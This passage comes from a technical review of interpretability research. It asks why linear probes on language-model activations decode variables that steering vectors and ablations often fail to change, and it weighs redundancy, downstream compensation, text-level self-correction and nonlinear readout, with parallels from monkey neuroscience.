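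Labels can also introduce a correlate. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct chains of thought, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model either reached the right answer without mentioning the error, corrected the error openly, or followed it to a wrong answer. A probe distinguished these three outcomes with 99.9% accuracy when a keyword rule supplied most of the labels, but accuracy on the same activations fell to 75.0% when a language model replaced the rule. The rule had counted words such as "actually" as signs of self-correction, even when they came from text the researchers inserted. The probe had therefore learned to detect the type of alteration, and a steering vector built from those labels would have had little to do with the model's reasoning.

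### What a truth probe reads

A probe's direction can also be a mixture, with some parts that affect the output and others that only predict it. Tiwari and colleagues took apart a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in this way. Their sparse autoencoder had a dictionary of 16,384 directions, from which it rebuilt each activation:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ, which is usually zero, is how active feature i is on the current input. The probe's reading splits up in the same way, with feature i contributing fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

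They ranked the features twice, once by the size of w·dᵢ and once by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to fᵢ. The top 200 of each ranking had 22 features in common, compared with about 2 expected by chance. Ablating features near the top of both rankings flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. But ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

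The gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. They also compared several ways of choosing 16 features:

| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative change in probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's actual readings | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
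| Highest alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity of the output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ablating the whole probe direction flipped 18.1%.

The first row of the table suggests that the probe mostly reads features the model does use. A feature's contribution to the reading depends on how active it is as well as its alignment with the probe. A feature with w·dᵢ = 0.9 and a typical activity of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with w·dᵢ = 0.3 and an activity of 5 contributes 1.5. When the ranking includes activity, the features that contribute most to the probe's reading also matter to the model. The experiment, which covers one model and one layer, is therefore stronger evidence that a probe shouldn't be judged by its weights alone than that the model doesn't use the direction. Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False" without improving accuracy,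 so the direction may control a tendency to answer "True" more than it controls honesty.

Tiwari and colleagues also explain why they avoided logistic regression, the most common kind of probe. Changing the penalty on large weights left its training accuracy between 98% and 100% but drastically changed which features had the largest weights. Of the features that ranked in the top 30 under either the strongest penalty or no penalty, only 7% did so under both (a Jaccard overlap of 0.07). Many combinations of correlates can predict the same label almost perfectly, so an analyst can't use accuracy to determine which of them the network uses.

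### One label, many causes

Suppose that a model makes three kinds of mistake equally often: it misreads the question, slips in the arithmetic, or recalls a false fact. Each kind moves the activation by one unit along its own axis. The difference of means between wrong and right answers is then (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and a probe that adds the three coordinates detects every mistake. Here is what happens to an answer with an arithmetic slip:

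| | Misreading | Slip | False fact | Probe reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract the difference of means | −⅓ | ⅔ | −⅓ | 0 |
| Subtract three times as much | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Subtracting a fixed vector at normal strength brings the probe's reading to zero, the value for a correct answer, but two thirds of the error remains. Tripling the strength removes the error but moves the other two coordinates to values that no real input produces. The direction to subtract depends on the error, so a fixed vector can't be right for every error.

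Another, simpler obstacle is that the label "wrong" doesn't specify the right answer. A fixed vector adds the same thing to every activation, so it can't supply an answer that differs from question to question. At best, it could encourage something generally useful, such as more careful checking.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* using a puzzle called ChainSearch. The model gets six numbers and must combine some of them to reach a target, writing out each step and backtracking from dead ends. At every step, an analyst can calculate whether a solution is still possible. For example, with 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, starting with 6 × 75 = 450 is a dead end, but after 10 × 50 = 500 the model only needs to subtract 75. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 3 million parameters from scratch, and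 it solved 71% of the puzzles. Near the end of its solutions, linear probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94.

Nwadike and colleagues made steering vectors from probe weights, from differences of means, and by optimising the vector directly to make a correct final answer more likely. They tried 236 combinations of vector, position, component and strength on 256 or 512 puzzles each, and none consistently helped. In the main tests on attention heads, the best vectors corrected 5 of 256 answers but made 3 or 4 others wrong. Steering did change the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked.

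We should probably expect this result even if the network does track whether the target is reachable. Reachability depends on the numbers that remain, so changing the network's estimate of it can't make an unreachable target reachable. At most, it might affect when the model backtracks.

Nwadike and colleagues directly optimised a vector with the model's earlier reasoning held fixed, then tested it while the model wrote a new solution. This mismatch weakens the test, even though the optimisation searched for any vector that works. Where the fixed reasoning had failed, the vector was optimised to produce a correct expression that didn't follow from that reasoning, which is not much like solving the puzzle. The tests could also miss a modest improvement. With 5 answers corrected and 3 spoiled out of 256, a true gain of up to about 3 percentage points is still plausible.

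Jia and Mu fitted a probe in Gemma-2-9B-IT to detect when the model would follow an inserted error, then steered the model by adding the probe's direction during 11,556 generations. The probe's direction had no more effect than random ones. Without steering, the model answered 93.9% of the examples in which it had followed the error incorrectly, and this rate stayed between 88% and 97% at every steering strength. At the largest positive strength, it was 90.9% with the probe's direction and 89.4% with a random one.

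Most of those generations provide little evidence about whether steering can prevent errors. The 5,400 that tested other layers, for instance, came mainly from examples in which the model had reached the right answer anyway. The evidence about examples in which the model follows the error comes from only 66 examples, steered at layer 21. The rate of following errors also combines several causes. It was 3.9% of altered chains for school arithmetic and 40.9% for a set of harder reasoning tasks, with rates for the individual harder tasks ranging from 16% to 97%.

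Kirin tried the widest range of directions, seven in all:

- the weights of a probe;
- the difference of means between successful and unsuccessful answers;
- a rescaled version of the probe's direction;
- the gradient of a probe's score;
- the outputs of three adapters, small networks trained to compute a change to the activations.

None of them consistently changed the success rate. One adapter had learned to favour the correct answer when the preceding text was supplied, but it had no effect when the model wrote freely, much like the optimised vector in ChainSearch. Another earned more reward during reinforcement learning. Its success rate on 12 new tasks was 47.9%, compared with 45.8% for a random direction and 43.8% without steering.

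These tests were too small to settle much. Most used between 6 and 18 tasks or scored examples, and the steering strength never exceeded 0.02. At that strength, a vector of length 1 changes a typical coordinate by about 0.0003. The directions also came from older probes, not from the one that predicted correctness early in the reasoning. Kirin acknowledges that the results don't rule out that some method could work.

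### A direction that the task also needs

*Decodable but Not Corrected* gives the most detailed argument that a direction can fail as a steering handle because it overlaps with other directions. It studies "overthinking" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A wrong answer to a medical question counts as overthinking if it follows long reasoning and the model answers the same question correctly in at least 60% of sampled attempts.

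Its main probe separates overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy. This is plain accuracy, though the abstract calls it balanced accuracy. Always guessing "not overthinking" would score 66.7%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, was 62.3%, because the probe caught only 34% of the overthinking cases. Weak decoding therefore partly explains why this vector failed to steer, though a probe that separated overthinking from correct answers did better, at 81.5%.

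The study tested 29 steering configurations on up to 1,273 questions, varying the vector, the layers and the dose. No configuration reliably improved accuracy. Vectors matched to the type of failure changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4) at a relative dose of about 17%. Ablating the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, correcting 131 wrong answers but making 177 correct ones wrong. Ten random directions, ablated on a subset of 300 questions, changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average, and the worst lowered it by 2.0 points.

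To explain this, the paper measures how much of the overthinking vector v is specific to overthinking:

specificity = 1 − cos²(v, m)

Here v is the mean activation for correct answers minus the mean for overthinking, and m, the general correctness direction, is the average of three such vectors, one for each type of failure. The specificity, which is the share of v's squared length that doesn't lie along m, was 0.119, so the other 88% does. The cosine between v and m is about 0.94, so a step of length 1 along v also moves the activation 0.94 along m. If later layers depend on the information along m, steering with v can't correct overthinking without disturbing that information. Adding m reduced accuracy by 12.1 points.

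The ablation result is good evidence that the direction is more than a correlate. The case for overlap is weaker. Some overlap is built in because v is one of the three vectors that make up m, and shuffling the failure labels still gave an average overlap of 63%. The vector m separates right answers from wrong ones, but its construction doesn't show that it carries medical reasoning. Because v and m are nearly parallel, overlap alone can't explain why steering with one did almost nothing while steering with the other did serious damage. The procedures also differed in other ways, including how they chose a vector for each question. The paper acknowledges that correct reasoning may instead require the overthinking direction itself.

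It also suggests that specificity might predict which directions will steer, because the direction for refusing requests had a specificity of 0.999, and adding it raised refusals from 4 to 9 out of 50 borderline prompts. But the comparison has only two points, refusal and overthinking. High specificity also can't be enough for a direction to steer, because random directions generally don't steer, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions overlaps with so little that its specificity would be about 0.9998.

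A more direct test would be to steer with only the part of v perpendicular to m. That part has about a third of v's length, so the analyst would have to scale it up. If the overlap spoils the steering, steering with the perpendicular part should correct some overthinking without the damage.

### What a failed vector leaves open

Defenders of the view that networks use these signals can reply that all these failures involve adding much the same vector to every input. That rules out very little. Let g(x) be the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the activation for input x. A small step v changes the average score by about

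v · (average of g(x))

This average can be close to zero even when every g(x) is large, if g(x) points in different directions for different inputs. The network could then depend heavily on the signal even though no fixed vector improves its answers.

Two of the studies found some support for this reply. In the medical study, a small nonlinear network that computed a separate change for each activation raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%. It corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. Jia and Mu replaced their single direction with eight, which changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 examples (25%) where the model had followed the error, compared with at most 5% for any single direction. Neither result is very secure, because the medical gain of 2.8 points is smaller than the 3.4-point spread between unsteered runs of the same model, and the 14 of 57 is the best result from 66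 combinations of settings.

Steering one cause of error at a time gives better evidence. Nwadike and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering how much a model reflects, or how often it switches approach, improved its accuracy. This fits the idea that wrongness is a summary of errors with different causes, where a vector can control one cause even though no vector controls wrongness as a whole.

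Success with a trained intervention wouldn't show that the network ordinarily uses the decoded signal. If every steering failure could be blamed on the choice of vector, no steering experiment could provide evidence that the network doesn't use the signal. Ablation is a fairer test because it removes the signal without requiring the analyst to know what to put in its place. If ablating the signal has no more effect than removing random directions, the case that the network doesn't use it becomes much stronger, although later layers may compensate for the loss.

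By that standard, these studies contain little evidence of unused variables. In both the work by Tiwari and colleagues and the medical study, ablating a decoded direction showed that the model's answers depended on it. The steering failures in ChainSearch, the looped model and the altered chains of thought are better evidence that correctness has no single control than that the networks do not use it. Grammatical phrase boundaries in BERT remain a more convincing example, because when Elazar and colleagues removed them at the end of the network, its ordinary word predictions were no worse.

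## Redundant copies and downstream compensation

A network can use a variable and still behave the same after an analyst changes it. The activations may hold several copies of the variable, and the analyst may have changed only some of them (redundancy). Alternatively, the analyst may have changed every copy at one layer, but later layers undid the change (compensation). Researchers often call both self-repair, although redundant copies exist before the intervention and compensation happens downstream of it.

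### Three copies of one variable

Suppose three coordinates each hold the same variable, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. On a false statement the activation is (−1, −1, −1). One network answers "true" if the three numbers add up to more than zero. Another answers "true" if most of them are positive.

| Intervention | New activation | Answer from the sum | Answer from the vote |
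|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1, −1) | False (−3) | False |
| Ablate the first copy | (0, −1, −1) | False (−2) | False |
| Flip the first copy | (1, −1, −1) | False (−1) | False |
| Add 5 to the first copy | (4, −1, −1) | True (+2) | False |
| Add the difference of means, (2, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | True (+3) | True |

Suppose a network stores a statement's truth value in three copies, each +1 for true and −1 for false, and all three are at −1. One readout answers "true" if the copies sum to more than zero, and another takes a majority vote of their signs. Flipping one copy to +1 changes neither answer, and a probe on either of the other two still decodes "false". Adding more than 3 to one copy changes the sum readout's answer, but no change to a single copy can change the majority vote.

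Redundancy therefore explains failed ablation more directly than failed addition. Ablating one copy removes at most that copy's contribution, here a third of the total, and the other two preserve the answer. With a summing readout, however, adding α to one copy raises the sum by α no matter how many other copies there are. Redundancy can explain a steering failure only if α was small or the readout limits how much any one copy counts, as the vote does.

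Adding the difference of means moves all three copies because each copy has a different average for true and false statements. The same holds for any number of linear copies at the layer and token where the analyst measured it. A probe's weights may concentrate on one copy. If the noise has variance 0.01 in the first copy and 1 in the others, its weights are proportional to (100, 1, 1), and a push along them puts 99.98% of its squared length into the first copy. Neither vector changes the copies at other tokens, and later layers can read the variable from those.

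### Refitting the probe after ablation

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether ablating a probe's direction removes the variable. The main experiments used four-layer networks of five architectures, trained to track the parity of a string of bits, the running product of a sequence of permutations, or the nesting depth of brackets. Jiang fitted a probe for the correct answer, ablated its direction, and fitted a new probe to what was left. In 58 of 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. Both probes scored 1.000 for nesting depth in a transformer, and they scored 0.987 and 0.988 for parity in Mamba, which carries a running state instead of using attention.

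Jiang illustrates this with the activation h = (y, y), where the probe uses the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y), so a new probe can still read y from the second. The network's accuracy collapses if it reads the first coordinate but doesn't change if it reads the second.

If a new probe can still decode a variable after one direction is ablated, the network doesn't necessarily keep spare copies of it. The activation (y, y) can be described as two copies of y, one in each coordinate, or as a single copy written along the diagonal (1, 1). Ablating one coordinate leaves y readable from the other, while ablating the diagonal removes it completely. More generally, ablating a probe's filter leaves whatever part of the variable's pattern isn't parallel to that filter, and if there is little noise, a new probe can read the remainder perfectly. The number of directions an analyst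 has to remove therefore doesn't measure how many copies the network keeps.

For a yes-or-no variable, ablating the difference of means is more thorough. It removes all covariance between the activations and the label, so a least-squares probe fitted to the same data afterwards gets weights of zero. Nonlinear traces of the variable can survive.

Ablating a direction might hurt a network simply because its activations vary a lot along it. To check this, Jiang drew 10,000 random directions, kept the 200 whose variance best matched the probe direction's, and ablated each one. In all four combinations of task and architecture tested, the probe direction did more damage than any of the 200. For nesting depth it cost the transformer 64% and Mamba 69%, while the matched directions cost less than 0.01% on average. For parity the costs were 32% and 19%. (Elsewhere the paper puts the cost of ablating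 one direction on parity at no more than 4.9%, so the exact sizes are doubtful.)

Jiang correctly concludes that neither a large drop nor a drop of zero shows whether the network needed the variable. But a large drop that no matched direction reproduces is still good evidence that the network uses something along the tested direction.

Jiang then removed the variable more thoroughly by repeatedly fitting and ablating directions, as Elazar and colleagues had done in BERT. This removed up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. On parity and permutations, it reduced accuracy above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Ablating random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%.

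Jiang takes this to mean that the task depended mostly on variables that had looked unused. However, most of these tests were at the last layer, where only a normalization and a linear output map remain. The output map is itself a linear readout of the answer, so the network could hardly succeed once no linear readout worked. The results for nesting depth are more informative because they come from earlier layers. Removing 32 directions there reduced performance by 83% in the transformer and by 56% and 67% in two versions of Mamba, while removing random subspaces reduced it by less than 4%.

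An error in the analyst's code can also make a network look robust. For Pythia, a family of small language models, the standard software returns a list of activations in which the last entry has already been through the final normalization. An analyst who fits a probe to that entry and then ablates the probe's direction from the layer's raw output will generally remove the wrong direction, because the normalization rescales each coordinate by its own factor. The code runs without an error message. Jiang had to discard a comparison for this reason. A similar mistake is easy to make with Mamba, because its software returns a layer's output and the running stream separately, and the stream alone is one layer out of date.

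### Steering that fades after a few layers

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a clear case of compensation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories one sentence at a time and, after each sentence, asked it to rate qualities such as how happy the story was. Linear probes predicted these ratings from activations on the story alone, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

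Bigelow and colleagues steered with a probe's weights at one layer, about a quarter of the way through the network, and the ratings did not change. Probes at later layers showed that the steering had an effect at first, but it disappeared within a few layers. When the researchers steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output. They conclude that later layers had been correcting the intervention.

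A fading probe reading can have other causes. If a layer adds f(h) to the residual stream, a push v at its input becomes

v + f(h + v) − f(h)

at its output. If the layer doesn't respond to the push, v passes through unchanged. But later layers keep adding to the stream, so v becomes a smaller share of it. A push of length 2 is a relative dose of 20% in a stream of length 10 and 5% in a stream of length 40. This is dilution, and it needs no correction. If the response points against v, the layer has removed part of the push. And if the response cancels v but adds something in another direction, the layer has rewritten the signal in a form that a later probe may miss.

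A probe's reading can drop in all three cases. To tell them apart, an analyst can run the same input with and without steering, subtract the activations at each later layer, and measure how much of the difference still lies along v. Under pure dilution, that amount stays constant across layers. If it shrinks, the analyst can check whether the rest of the difference still affects the output.

In the same paper, steering with a difference of means worked at a single layer, which complicates the repair explanation. If later layers restored the correct representation of how happy a story is, they should have undone that push too. The probe's weights may instead have been a poor direction to add, as in the birth-year experiments of Emneby and colleagues. Steering at eight layers also adds up to eight times as much in total, so it may have worked partly because the total push was larger. Comparing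 it with one push eight times as large would help test this. Over a range of layers, though, the probe vectors' largest effect on the intended emotion exceeded that of the difference of means.

Other experiments suggest that successful steering vectors do persist. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. In all 14 cases, the steering effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, around layers 22 to 24 in a Qwen model and 18 to 25 in a Llama model. The network apparently did not quickly convert the vector into a self-sustaining change, but needed it to remain in the residual stream through most of the layers.

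A probe at a later layer can miss an intervention that works. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained separate steering vectors for different layers. The change caused by an early vector soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers, so a probe that measured only those later directions would have detected almost none of it.

Steering at more layers has had mixed results, though it would be expected to help routinely if later layers routinely undid steering. In *First-Order Steering* (2026), steering at all layers instead of one raised the rate at which a Qwen model showed the intended behaviours from 64.7% to 81.2%. The rate barely changed in a Gemma model, from 32.0% to 34.3%, and fell in a Mistral model, from 42.5% to 35.4%.

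*CircuitSteer* (2026) compares steering at one to four layers. With ordinary contrastive vectors, computed as differences of means, steering at more layers barely increased the effect but made the text much less natural. With vectors chosen to align across layers, the effect grew with each added layer. How the vectors interact seems to matter more than how many there are.

### From the Hydra effect to standing counterweights

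The idea of self-repair came from ablation experiments. Researchers studying GPT-2 had noticed "backup" attention heads, which contributed more to the answer when the usual heads were ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on unrelated prompts, attention layer 20 contributed more to the predicted word. Late feedforward layers, which normally suppress the leading word, also suppressed it less. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might encourage backups.

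Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

change in the output logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it

If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. This repair occurred in several model families. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. The final normalization may account for 30% of the repair, because it amplifies what remains when ablation shrinks the residual stream. The rest probably has no single explanation.

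Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one: the components that seem to repair the damage were already opposing the signal before anyone removed it. In a simple case, an early neuron contributes +1 to the output and a later one, which reads it, contributes −0.4 times as much:

| Early neuron | Later counterweight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (normal) | −0.4 | 0.6 |
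| 0 (ablated) | 0 | 0 |
| +2 (steered) | −0.8 | 1.2 |

Suppose an early neuron adds 1 to the output and later components respond by subtracting 0.4. Ablating the neuron lowers the output by only 0.6, because the subtraction stops too. This looks as if the network repaired the missing 0.4, but no component switched on. Steering is weakened in the same way, because adding 1 to the neuron raises the output by only 0.6. A larger addition makes up for the loss, so later components can block steering completely only if together they cancel the whole signal.

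Ahmad and colleagues tested for downstream compensation in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They set these neurons to values between those for a true statement and its false twin, then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the answer. For 68 of them, the contribution rose or fell reliably with the neurons' signal. Of these, 52 counteracted the signal and 16 passed it on. Straight lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the contributions at intermediate levels well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that switched on only after the signal fell below some level would have produced a bend.

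That is good evidence against a sudden reaction in these directions, but many smooth curves would look straight over such a short range of doses, as they acknowledge. The experiment also covers only one task, with one-word answers, and only directions that write words related to truth or falsity. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found, but the two studies disturbed different components in different models.

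Neighbouring layers show a similar opposition. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream. On ordinary text with no intervention, a layer's contribution typically pointed partly against the previous layer's in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Scaling one layer's contribution up or down made the next layer's opposition grow or shrink roughly in proportion.

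The later layers opposed only some of what earlier layers wrote. Patrawala and colleagues approximated a layer's response to small pushes by a matrix and found its eigenvalues. A push along a direction with eigenvalue λ leaves the layer at (1 + λ) times its original size. Where layers opposed each other, the directions in which the earlier layer wrote most strongly had eigenvalues clustered near −1, which almost cancels a push, and near 0.5, which makes it about 1.5 times as large. A similar calculation for the two kinds of vector in *Stories in Space* might show why only one of them worked at a single layer.

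They suggest that this correction is why steering often needs very large pushes, though they did not test this on steering vectors. To get clean eigenvalues, they averaged the matrix with its transpose, which preserves how much of a push remains along its own direction but not what the layer writes in other directions. An eigenvalue of −1 therefore doesn't show that the layer discarded the signal, because the layer may have passed it on in another form.

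### Correcting course in the text

A language model can also recover from steering by correcting itself in the text it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain, for example, how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic, such as body positions. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes started off topic, wrote something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question although the steering continued. It restarted and improved in 3.8% of 4,877 responses. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses.

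One study found 26 autoencoder features that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these features to zero cut the share of responses in which the model restarted its answer from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features did not reduce it. The features therefore contribute to recovery, but they don't seem to detect the steering itself. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for a steered model given such an opening. Most of the detection can therefore come from reading the text.

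Staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain this way. McKenzie and colleagues compared the model's own corrected text with an on-topic opening of equal length, under the same steering. The model's own text produced 2.1 times as much improvement over having no opening.

In steering experiments with long answers, this kind of recovery might hide an early effect from a judge who reads only the end of the response. It can't explain a failure to change a one-word answer or a single rating, because the model has no text of its own to react to.

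### Silencing the parietal cortex

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey brain where neurons track the evidence for one choice over another. In 2016, Katz and colleagues silenced LIP while monkeys judged which way a field of dots was moving. This did not affect the monkeys' decisions, so LIP appeared not to contribute to them, even though its activity predicted them.

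Yet silencing LIP does affect other choices. In *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen, 2018), two monkeys chose between equally rewarded targets on the left and right. Silencing LIP on one side of the brain reduced eye movements to targets on the opposite side by 23% to 36%, and reaches by 11% to 12%.

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) returned to judgements with a correct answer. They trained two monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots and two to judge which of two targets had appeared first. They mapped the relevant neurons in one hemisphere, silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as the earlier studies had, and then followed the animals' behaviour trial by trial.

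In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. This bias then faded and was almost gone by trial 500. It also weakened from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received the drug muscimol. The fourth received a different treatment at varying doses, which could have hidden such a trend. Recordings showed that the neurons stayed silent throughout each session, so the silenced tissue had not recovered. The two monkeys tested on a simple choice between treats at the end of the experiment still neglected the affected side, so the compensation was specific to the trained task.

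Averaging over a whole session could have hidden most of this effect. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies also silenced only some of the relevant neurons, which would have made the bias smaller and compensation faster. Differences between the tasks may have contributed too. The experiment doesn't show which part of the brain compensated.

Compensation can be even faster. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress neurons in a visual area that responds to motion. This biased the monkeys' judgments of direction only temporarily, which Jeurissen and colleagues describe as compensation within a single trial.

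A null result therefore doesn't show whether the signal was unused or the rest of the system made up for its loss. The same holds for steering, although an artificial network has fewer ways to compensate. Its weights normally stay fixed during an experiment, so it can't relearn a task over 500 trials as a monkey can. It can compensate only within one pass through its layers or through the text it has already written.

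An analyst can check for compensation by looking for the intervention's effect in the next layer, much as Jeurissen and colleagues looked at the first 100 trials. The analyst can also repeat the intervention while holding suspected compensating components at the values they had in the unsteered run. If the output now changes, those components were hiding the effect. Holding every later component fixed would be a mistake, because some of them may turn the signal into behaviour.

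Intervening near the output also leaves fewer later layers that could compensate for the change, which strengthens the evidence that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries at the end of the network.

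## Nonlinear readout and effects that depend on the input

A linear probe can decode a variable that later layers read through a nonlinear function. Adding a fixed vector then has different effects on different inputs. It may produce the intended change on some, no change on others and the opposite change on the rest. An analyst who looks only at the average effect, or tries only one steering strength, can easily conclude that the network doesn't use the variable.

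### The gradient as a local readout

As before, a small step of size α along v changes an output F, such as the logit of "yes", by about

α v·g(h)

where g(h) is the gradient of F at the activation h. For small changes, the gradient is therefore the readout. If F is linear, g is the same everywhere, so adding αv changes the output by the same amount on every input. If F is nonlinear, g varies between inputs, and so does the effect of v. Transformers have several sources of nonlinearity, including the activation functions in feedforward layers, the attention weights and normalization. A large push can do much more than the gradient predicts, or much less.

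### Saturation and gating

Saturation occurs when an output is so close to its limit that changing the input hardly changes it. Suppose a network answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no". At z = 0 the probability is 0.5, and a steering vector that lowers z by 1 reduces it by 0.23. At z = 6 the probability is 0.9975, and the same push reduces it by only 0.004. Bringing this probability down to 0.5 would take a push six times as large.

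For this reason, steering effects are easier to compare in logits than in probabilities. Billa found that steering a number's parity changed probabilities by less than 0.01, but the logits could have changed considerably if those probabilities started near 0 or 1. Reporting logits doesn't help when saturation happens inside the network, for example in a neuron that is already fully off.

Gating occurs when one variable determines how the network uses another. Suppose s is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and c is +1 if the question is "Is this true?" and −1 if it is "Is this false?". The right answer is c × s, where +1 means "yes". An analyst takes false statements and adds 2 to s:

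| Question | c | Answer before | Answer after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this true? | +1 | −1 (no) | +1 (yes) | +2 |
| Is this false? | −1 | +1 (yes) | −1 (no) | −2 |

Steering works on both questions, since it changes each answer to the correct one for a true statement. But if the two questions are equally common, the average change in "yes" answers is zero. The gradient with respect to s is c, which is nonzero on every input but averages to zero. A gate can also close completely. If c = 0 whenever the user asks for a translation, steering s has no effect on translations, even though the network uses s in other contexts.

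### A squared readout in visual cortex

In *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021) studied a task that requires a nonlinear readout. They recorded from the visual area V1 while two monkeys judged whether the orientation of a striped pattern came from a narrow or a wide range. The best strategy is to answer "wide" when the orientation is far from the average in either direction, which means thresholding x², where x is the deviation from the average.

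Orientation itself is linearly decodable from V1. But suppose an experimenter could shift the orientation that V1 represents by 2 degrees. At x = 10, x² would rise by 44, making "wide" more likely. At x = −10, it would fall by 36, making "wide" less likely. The average change is only 4, so steering a variable that the monkey relies on would look nearly useless. (Yang and colleagues recorded activity and didn't stimulate the neurons, so nobody has tested this prediction.)

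Their evidence that the monkeys used nonlinear information comes from a theoretical result. If an animal makes the best possible use of a feature of its neural activity, then the feature's correlation with the animal's choices, among stimuli of the same category, should equal

(how well the feature discriminates the categories) / (how well the animal does)

Yang and colleagues tested features that included squares of individual responses and products of pairs. In one monkey, measured and predicted correlations agreed with a coefficient of 0.65 for squares and 0.53 for products. In the other, the coefficients were 0.83 and 0.72. They estimated the efficiency of the monkeys' decoding at 0.75 and 0.96, where 1 is optimal. When they shuffled responses across trials with different orientations, the coefficients fell to between 0.04 and 0.11. The nonlinear signal therefore came from variation in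 orientation rather than noise in the neurons.

This evidence is still correlational, and redundancy makes many imperfect decoders look nearly optimal.

Yang and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which nonlinearity prevents the probe from detecting a variable. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to an edge with white on the left and be equally suppressed when white is on the right. If both kinds of edge are equally common, its average response is zero at every orientation, so a difference of means can't detect orientation. Squaring the response recovers the orientation.

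### Vectors that push some inputs the wrong way

Language model experiments show the same variation between inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 sets of two-choice questions on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Each set concerned one behaviour, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week. For each behaviour they computed a difference of means from 250 questions, using activations at layer 13 with either the matching or the other answer filled in. They added this vector on 500 new questions and measured the change in

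logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

The average across all behaviours rose, but the difference fell on about a third of the questions. The share that moved the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour. Adding instructions or examples to the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. None of the seven kinds of prompt was clearly more reliable than the others.

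The worst of these figures are less dramatic than they look, because any drop counts, however small. A vector that does almost nothing will still move about half of the questions the wrong way, so a rate of 50% can come from a useless vector or from a strong one with opposite effects on different inputs.

The question format also requires a kind of gating, because the matching answer is "A" on some questions and "B" on others. If a vector raised the logit of "A" by 1 on every question, the measured difference would rise by 1 in the first group and fall by 1 in the second. To favour the matching answer every time, the network has to combine the vector with the order of the options, which a purely linear readout can't do. Earlier work by Tan and colleagues on the same data traced part of the unreliability to models favouring particular answer tokens.

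Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict reliability. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation difference for each individual question. The other is how well the two kinds of answer separate along the steering vector, measured by

d′ = distance between the two means / typical standard deviation

Behaviours that scored higher on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

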